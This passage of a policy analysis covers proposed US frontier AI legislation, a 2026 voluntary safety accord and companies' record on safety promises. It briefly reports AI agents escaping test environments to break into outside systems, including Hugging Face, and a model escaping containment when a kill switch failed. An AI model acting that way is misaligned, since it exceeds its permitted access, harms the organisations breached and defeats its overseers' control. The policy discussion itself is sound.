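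The length of the override also affects Congress's bargaining power. AI companies want to avoid 50 sets of rules, so Congress can offer an override in exchange for safety duties. The June draft's override would have expired after three years, so the companies would have needed a new deal, and Congress could have asked for more. A permanent override would give them much less reason to negotiate again. The FRONTIER Act is better than the June draft on scope but worse on duration. Its sponsors could keep the narrow list and add an expiry date for the override, while leaving the federal duties in place.

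### Months with neither state nor federal rules

The FRONTIER Act has no delayed start for its override, so states would lose their power on the day the bill became law. Most of the federal duties would start later. If Congress passed the July text and the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the dates would be:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The override begins. So do the duty to publish model cards and the federal power to stop a model. |
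| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the rules on safety frameworks and auditor licenses, and for a channel to receive incident reports. |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework and hired a compliance auditor. |
| August 28, 2028 | The largest developers must have hired a licensed auditor to judge their safeguards, if the first license came a year earlier. |

If the override covered the existing state laws, then for the first 12 months no law would require developers to publish or follow a safety framework. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online, and a company that lied about its practices might still break consumer protection law. But if a developer quietly dropped a promised test in June 2027, neither California nor the federal government could penalize it for doing so.

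The gap in incident reporting would be shorter, at up to six months. Developers would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 72-hour rule for other incidents depends on a reporting channel that the Under Secretary would have six months to set up.

These dates assume that officials meet their deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, cited a precedent for delay when it criticized a different plan for governing frontier AI. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of which incidents companies had to report was still not settled.

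The effect of a missed deadline would depend on the duty. The duty to publish a framework starts after a year even if the Under Secretary has written no rules, although the framework could then be as thin as xAI's. But if an administration never licensed an auditor, the duty to hire one would never begin, and states still could not require such audits themselves. Someone could sue over the missed rulemaking deadline, but a court is unlikely to order officials to license a particular auditor.

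Similarly, if the June draft's three-year override had started at enactment, about a third of that period would have passed before companies had to publish their frameworks.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). The simplest way to do this would be to end each state duty on the day the matching federal duty takes effect. The extra cost would be small because the largest developers already comply with California's rules, though companies might object to following state rules that are about to end.

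### Would a floor mean doing everything twice?

The main drawback of a federal floor is duplication. A developer could have to send one incident report to the federal government and others to California, New York and Illinois, with different forms and deadlines. During an emergency, filing these reports would take up time that its engineers and lawyers could spend on the problem.

California's law already offers a partial solution. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that follows the federal rules then satisfies California's, even if the federal rules don't require a report to the state. The FRONTIER Act would be a good candidate because its reporting rules are generally stricter than California's.

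This option covers only incident reports; SB 53 does not let a developer replace its California safety framework with a federal one. A company could probably write one document that satisfied both laws, because the sponsors of the federal bills borrowed heavily from California. The state could also extend the option to frameworks, which would address much of the complaint about a patchwork while preserving its power to act if the federal rules became weaker.

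A federal minimum that states can exceed would be harder to justify if states began to pass conflicting rules, such as one requiring developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret. Congress could override state laws that directly conflict without banning every stricter rule.

### Who accepted the bargain, and who rejected it

Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a national framework as a way to protect people from new risks while keeping the United States ahead in AI. In his office's July announcement, he promised developers "clear rules of the road". Rep. Houchin argued there that the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. Their co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork" and warned that time to get AI policy right was running out.

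The existing patchwork of frontier safety laws consists of three similar state laws, so the case for one national rule depends mostly on what states might do next. Supporters of preemption expect future state laws to be burdensome, but Bullock expects that some will be needed.

Although Bullock judged the June draft "net-negative" as written, he thought many critics underestimated the harm of doing nothing. He argued that without legislation, national-security officials would keep improvising case by case, as they had with Fable 5.

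House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also reported opposition from labor unions and consumer advocates. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this was a little unfair because hardly any other federal bill at the time came close. His reply answers the charge that the draft's safety rules were weak by federal standards, but not the objection of someone who would rather keep state laws than trade them for an inadequate federal one.

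The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, reached a similar conclusion in politer terms. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Washington Examiner that he appreciated a serious bipartisan attempt but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That overstates the case against the draft as a whole, because it includes frontier safety duties. It is closer to the truth for the people those laws protect, because the frontier duties address different harms.

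Some Republicans object to the override itself. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Better safety rules or a narrower list of preempted subjects might not win over someone with that view. The sponsors therefore risk losing both Republicans who defend state power and Democrats who want stronger protections.

Other supporters of preemption, including the White House in its March 2026 framework, want it to go much further. For industry groups such as NetChoice, which disliked the audits in the June draft, the FRONTIER Act is worse than that draft because it preempts less state law and keeps audits. Developers would still face different state rules on many subjects, including chatbots for children. A company that wants one set of rules can fairly object to this, but the FRONTIER Act contains no federal rules on those subjects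 to replace the state ones.

The narrower override changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had objected mainly to the breadth of the June clause and now backs the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock opposed the June draft but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the bill was meaningfully better than the draft but that important issues remained. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it applies to only a handful of companies.

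Trahan's office collected most of these comments for a press release, so they are not representative. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted critical changes. But Bullock's reversal is informative because he had said in advance what would satisfy him.

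## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept some safety promises without being legally required to, including a few that required them to give something up. They have a better record of publishing documents and giving outside testers access than of holding back models. In many cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise, because the promise was vague or the company never disclosed what it did.

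Whether AI companies keep their safety promises became a more pressing question on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed an accord on frontier AI safety. According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation the federal government's response to an alarming series of AI failures.

### The text of the September 2026 accord

The accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

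Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in nearly full detail:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
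2. An internal team. The company gives a team the power to check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent organization makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. A board committee. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

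A filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, for example, would belong to the first layer. The internal team would check that engineers had not switched it off to speed up a product, the auditor would test it independently, and the committee would hear if it kept failing and nobody fixed it. Large banks manage financial risk in a similar way.

Mascellino connects the clause about hacking with disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes.

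The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that writing the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks was more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What the companies did not promise

The accord covers only one of the five kinds of safeguard in the federal debate, the outside audit, but none of the light-touch texts of 2025 and early 2026 provided for one. The companies did not promise in the accord to publish safety frameworks or model cards, report incidents to the government, submit models for official testing, or accept an order to withdraw a model. Some have made some of these promises elsewhere, such as in their testing agreements with CAISI.

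The original text also contained no deadlines. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out that it mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its word, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This recreates the problem of auditors who depend on their clients, without the licensing that the FRONTIER Act would require of auditors who judge the largest developers' safeguards.

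The wording of the third layer is a subtler weakness. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a pathogen, a filter that did so could pass the audit. An ambitious auditor could read the phrase more broadly and assess whether the controls actually keep people safe, but a company that disliked the findings could argue that the auditor's task under the text is narrower.

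It is also unclear what "remediated" means when the only real remedy is to delay a model. A company can fix a broken filter in a day. But if an evaluator found that nobody could make a new model safe enough, the committee would have to choose between releasing it and heeding the warning, and the accord contains no threshold for making that decision.

Still, a short voluntary text can bring outside scrutiny sooner than a bill. Companies could have outside auditors at work within months, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the first assessment of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate might come two years after enactment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

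### "Morally binding"

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

A moral obligation can still influence a company if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Given that concern, a company found to have no auditor would be under pressure to explain why. But the public can only criticize a company for failures it knows about, and the companies did not promise to disclose theirs.

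The president could apply pressure himself, as his administration did to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it is uncertain whether he would. He opposes new federal AI legislation and has political ties to some of the signatories. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president.

Consumer protection law may offer a narrower way to enforce voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might be able to act against a developer that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one, but probably not against a developer that commissioned a weak audit.

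### What the signatories have done since

On the day of the signing, the president said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. Five days later he picked four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It is unclear whether the force is the board he was considering or a separate body. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the president said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

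The force met the six companies on December 3, and they agreed on the dates that the accord had lacked. The White House statement names SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier in the year, in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
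| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would also be informative.

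The order of the deadlines is a little odd. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee could meet the day the standards take effect, when it could review little except whether the company had filled the posts. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about the committee is weaker than the rest, because each company "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies could each adopt different ones.

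A team with the right responsibilities can also lack influence. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball recounts that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing. OpenAI already employed people who saw a problem, so the second layer would have helped only if "empower" had meant letting those people stop the work.

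### The promises of 2023

Similar accords came before this one. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* cites earlier White House commitments and partnerships with CAISI as existing building blocks for a national safety regime. How well they can support such a regime depends on whether companies kept their promises.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and to research the risks that AI poses to society. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues,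 but no federal regulations have done so.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of those commitments. It scores all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. This commitment bears most directly on catastrophe, but the public evidence for it is the least reliable. A company may reasonably keep its security measures private, so a zero could mean either that it disclosed nothing or that it protects its weights poorly.

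The study therefore shows that the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke the rest. That is still a poor result for commitments that several companies had made to build public trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

The 2026 accord follows little of that advice. It is stronger than the 2023 text on outside audits and the board's role. But it has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to report publicly on models, and it does not mention protecting model weights.

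### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20, including all six signatories of the 2026 accord. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

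On its face this was much more demanding than the 2026 accord because it had a deadline, a published document and a condition for stopping.

Companies did fairly well at publishing the safety frameworks they had promised. Twelve had published one by late 2025, although no American law required it at the time. Some were late. xAI, for example, brought a draft to the Paris summit, gave itself until May to finish it, and published the final version in August. The other eight signatories missed the deadline they had publicly committed to and faced few consequences.

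The companies did much worse on the content of their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

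Some of the low marks reflect a high standard. A framework for a technology a few years old will look less thorough than the safety case for a nuclear plant, and a company could fall short of the 65 criteria without breaking its promises. Companies have less excuse for generally not specifying the capability level at which they would pause development, since a threshold for stopping was the core of the Seoul promise. Without that threshold, a company can say it has complied while postponing the hard decisions.

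### What the indexes measure

Two regular scorecards cover a wider range of company behavior.

The AI Safety Index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, were all in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems much smarter than people.

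The institute's politics are a reason to treat the absolute grades with some caution, since a panel could give the same conduct a B or a D depending on how much danger it expects. The companies' ranking is more informative. Companies with the same technology, market and laws received quite different grades, so neither competition nor the lack of a statute fully explains poor practice.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to report directly to them and many revealed new information. It fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Most frontier companies scored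 in the middle.

The rise suggests that outside attention can get companies to disclose more without a law. The fall suggests that the effect may not last, though the two editions are not strictly comparable because the later one added new questions and new companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For example, if ten companies averaged 58 and three secretive newcomers scored 20 each, the overall average would drop to 49 even if no company had become more secretive.

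Neither scorecard measures safety directly. IBM's score of 95 reflects extensive disclosure, and its models are not the ones biosecurity experts worry about. A company can raise its score by writing more about its practices without improving them. Grades based mainly on published material are better at identifying companies that withhold information than companies whose conduct doesn't match their careful documents. Finding that mismatch requires someone to inspect the company from the inside.

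### Evaluators inside the companies

At the signing, President Trump was doubtful about giving outsiders access to the models, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Two of the signatories have since tried giving outsiders such access.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given access much like an employee's to six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication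 to be delayed.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. METR has less power than those examiners, because Anthropic could end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR also cannot order the company to change its practices, as a bank regulator can. But it can publish the kind of findings that bank examiners normally keep confidential.

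METR used that freedom on November 5. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The faster pace matters for catastrophic risk because dangerous abilities may arrive before the company or anyone else has prepared for them.

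METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it understated the acceleration. Outsiders with only that report would have had no good way to discover this. Anthropic had kept its promise to publish, but the report was misleading on a point that the company's own safety policy treats as important.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimate concerned progress that had already happened, so the two still partly disagree. The timing doesn't show whether METR's work prompted the admission. Securities law may also have encouraged candor, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing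 can face lawsuits.

The episode also showed the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding the evidence also suited Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot judge which reason weighed more. Nor can they check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion. They have to take METR's word for it, though that is better than relying on Anthropic alone.

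OpenAI's arrangement is too new to judge. The power to ask for delays could matter a good deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful after its release. Having four evaluators instead of one should make a serious problem harder to hide, unless it falls outside the scope of all four.

Both companies could plausibly count these evaluators toward the accord's third layer. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until December 31 to name theirs.

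### Promises kept at a cost

The most convincing evidence that companies keep voluntary promises comes from cases where doing so was inconvenient. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters against biological and chemical weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections. The filters used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions from scientists.

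Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology under its own framework, without definite proof that it was. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and no other American law required either decision.

Companies have also admitted to embarrassing failures. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehavior, most of which California's law probably did not require it to report. Shortly before the accord, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and a kill switch failed, according to a TechSpot headline. A pause like that is expensive, but it should have come before the failure.

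Even so, the disclosures were uneven, since Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach until September. A company that reports voluntarily can also choose when to report.

### Promises delayed, weakened or dropped

Sometimes a company breaks a safety promise only by publishing a document late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental, but people were already using it, and a safety document is most useful before people start using a model.

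Other companies have changed their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It set conditions for doing so, including first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. But under such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

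Anthropic, which has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, went further in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them, reasoning that a pause by one developer would achieve little if its rivals carried on. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to consider delays in narrower circumstances. METR later found shortcomings in one of the risk reports.

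OpenAI did not deliver on an older pledge. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the research team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Cost explains much of this pattern but not all of it, since the stricter protections for Opus 4 also cost money. Competition seems to matter more. Anthropic could add filters and still sell its model, whereas a pause would have sent customers to OpenAI and Google without removing the danger from those companies' models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited rivals' behavior as a reason for loosening their commitments.

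A joint accord could in principle solve that problem, because a company gives up less by being careful if its main rivals are bound in the same way. The 2026 signatories include most of the leading American developers, and they have agreed to keep meeting to set standards. But each would need to see whether the others were complying, and they have not promised to share their auditors' findings with one another or the public. They have also not agreed on any condition under which they would all hold back a model, the kind of promise that single companies have found hardest to keep.

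## Is reliance on voluntary standards and testing enough?

Supporters of voluntary arrangements need to show only that binding rules, written now and enforced by this administration or the next, would do worse, even if companies sometimes break their promises. Safety advocates accept some of the supporters' premises, including that the science is immature and that officials can abuse power over AI companies.

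### The case for staying voluntary

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws as putting "getting regulation right over getting it fast". The Senate Commerce Committee quoted him in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements. The same reasoning applies to federal rules. If nobody can reliably measure how much a model would help a beginner make a pathogen, a legislator who writes a limit into law is guessing. Kristian Stout, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), praised the White House's March framework for focusing on "harms rather than speculative risks".

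Rules also go out of date. CSIS traces the computing thresholds in American bills to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding rules, concedes that models trained with less computation may eventually match today's best models. A company can revise its own test in a week, while Congress might need years to amend a statute.

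Republican leaders talk most about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that the country would lose its lead under a moratorium on development, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Cruz told a 2025 hearing that a Chinese victory could bring "an order built on surveillance and coercion", according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. If Cruz is right, even a small delay could do great harm. But Johnson was arguing against a halt to development, and none of the main bills in Congress would impose one.

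Start-ups worry that compliance costs favor larger rivals. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, wrote in the same collection as Rinehart that complying with many state regimes on a "paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. A company with billions in revenue can afford the lawyers, and might welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The frontier bills mostly avoid this problem by exempting small developers from the expensive duties, though a later Congress could extend those duties to them.

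Voluntary standards would also operate alongside existing law. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", Cruz said at the 2025 hearing. President Trump has similarly written that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies. The companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a developer whose model helped kill thousands of people would lose customers, face lawsuits and probably bring on the harsh regulation it hoped to avoid. Basu reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the signing of the September accord.

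Some supporters of voluntary testing also propose how it should work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed that developers agree to share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, endorsed the idea because it needs no new law. The institute fears that any regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner defended CAISI's testing as an "early alert system" that policymakers already have.

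Most of these people want Congress to act. Thierer (2025) urged a House subcommittee to write a clear national framework promptly. Earlier that year, he had suggested that Congress might put CAISI into law, according to MLex's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. Reason (2026) reported that he later described the administration's policy as a "try-first" approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the March framework for offering businesses clarity, and the Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon* praised it for fitting into three pages. They want a federal law that restrains the states and supports voluntary testing, but disagree with safety advocates about whether it should also impose requirements on frontier developers.

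### Verdicts on the framework, the order and the accord

The March framework gave safety advocates little to assess, because only one of its recommendations concerned frontier models. Even the favorable commentary in Truth on the Market called it thin on details. It was out of date within weeks, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. CSIS concluded that the administration's deregulatory approach showed its limits when a model crossed a threshold that voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". So the argument that rules age quickly applies to light-touch plans too. An outdated voluntary plan is easier to replace than an outdated statute, but someone still has to notice in time that it needs replacing.

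In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the president that Mythos required a shift away from voluntary oversight led by developers. Brad Carson, the group's president, called the administration's plans promising but said that "voluntary commitments will not cut it". The group called the June order one of the federal government's strongest actions yet on the security risks of frontier models (Rocco, *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*), but it still wanted Congress to make the safeguards compulsory.

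Bullock, who works at LawAI, was more critical of the order's approach. He wrote that a program "made up on the fly" and run case by case could never be as effective or as democratically legitimate as a well-designed law. He objects to the program's structure as much as its leniency, so a stricter voluntary program would not satisfy him.

The September accord drew similar reactions. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter stressed that the commitments were voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On the day of the signing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also reported that when reporters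 asked the president why tech leaders deserved that trust, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

A more patient view is that voluntary commitments are a step toward law. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wants the industry to work out how to regulate itself and what should happen to companies that fall short. Congress could then "codify some of" these measures. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how informal commitments can become binding rules. The accord also leaves room for this, but the companies' 2023 commitments were meant to be temporary too.

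### What the critics want instead

People who agree that the present arrangements fall short want quite different things.

Bullock accepts light rules as long as they are binding. He approves of the light touch in California's SB 53, but wants federal officials to have the power to reject documents that lack substance and to enforce auditors' findings.

Like the policy analyst Anton Leicht, Bullock also prioritizes building expertise inside the federal government. He argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government could carry it out. It cannot build the necessary skill in days or even months, so it should start now. On this view, a mediocre law that gives officials something to practice on could be more valuable than its immediate effect on safety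 suggests.

This argument has wide appeal. OpenAI points out in its proposal for a federal framework that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed a bill supporting NIST-led standards, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026). Ball and Frazier's plan would also teach officials about new models, without requiring a statute. But officials with this expertise may still lack the power to stop a danger they understand.

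That worry drives Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which sets out the most detailed alternative. Its rules would cover a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the plan has no revenue test. It works as follows:

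- The government sets minimum standards for every safety framework, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Later versions may not expose the public to more danger than earlier ones.
- Government examiners test the models and inspect the company. Private auditors may eventually help check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government may judge whether the framework is good enough.
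- Companies report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and report major changes within four business days.
- Senior officials can halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it.

The law would expire after nine years, and states could go further in the meantime.

The 72-hour limit improves on the FRONTIER Act, which would let a provisional order last up to 45 days. If the rule had applied to the Fable 5 order of June 12, officials would have had to go to court by June 15 with substantial evidence of severe harm, or let Anthropic switch the model back on. The promise that safety margins never shrink is riskier. If the first regulators set a margin that later evidence showed to be pointless, the government might have to keep it until the law expired.

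Members of both parties also want the government to be able to shut down models. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, Roll Call reported. The bill revives an idea from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS notes that the shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 and that the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left it out.

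Others think none of this goes far enough. The Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, backed by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Bengio argued that the public needs a much stronger say in these decisions. A newer movement, Team Human, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. People who think no company can yet build superintelligence safely will not be reassured by an audit of how a company is building it, but they may still support the audit as a way to learn how close the danger is.

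### Do companies have enough reason to avoid disaster?

Companies have good reason to prevent harm to their customers, because customers can leave. They have less incentive to prevent harm so large that they could never pay for the damage.

Even a very valuable company can have too little financial reason to delay a dangerous model. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $20 billion, because they can lose at most the $2 trillion the company is worth. If the company could remove the danger by waiting six months, at a cost of $50 billion, the delay would be worth it for society but not for the shareholders. Executives may still choose to wait, since they may care about more than the share price and would have to live through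 the catastrophe too.

The $2 trillion figure is plausible. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a higher valuation and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning proves little by itself, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. OpenAI's conduct that week is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he saw a conflict between listing and safety and was willing to give something up. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

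Some of the best evidence comes from the AI companies. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September their chief executives were asking for regulation while the president and Congress held back. Their requests suggest they don't think the market already makes everyone careful enough. But their motives are mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology explained that OpenAI's June blueprint proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the substance of the state laws and then override the states. That would give OpenAI one rulebook instead of several, which would benefit the company even if safety didn't improve.

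Competition makes the problem worse. In research published in June, Anthropic argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control how fast AI accelerates its own development, according to Fortune (2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune it would be "insane" to hand that process over entirely to systems that are not clearly aligned. A company might agree with him and still carry on, because stopping alone would mostly help its rivals. Companies have weakened their voluntary commitments mainly where keeping them would have put them behind, which is consistent with this explanation.

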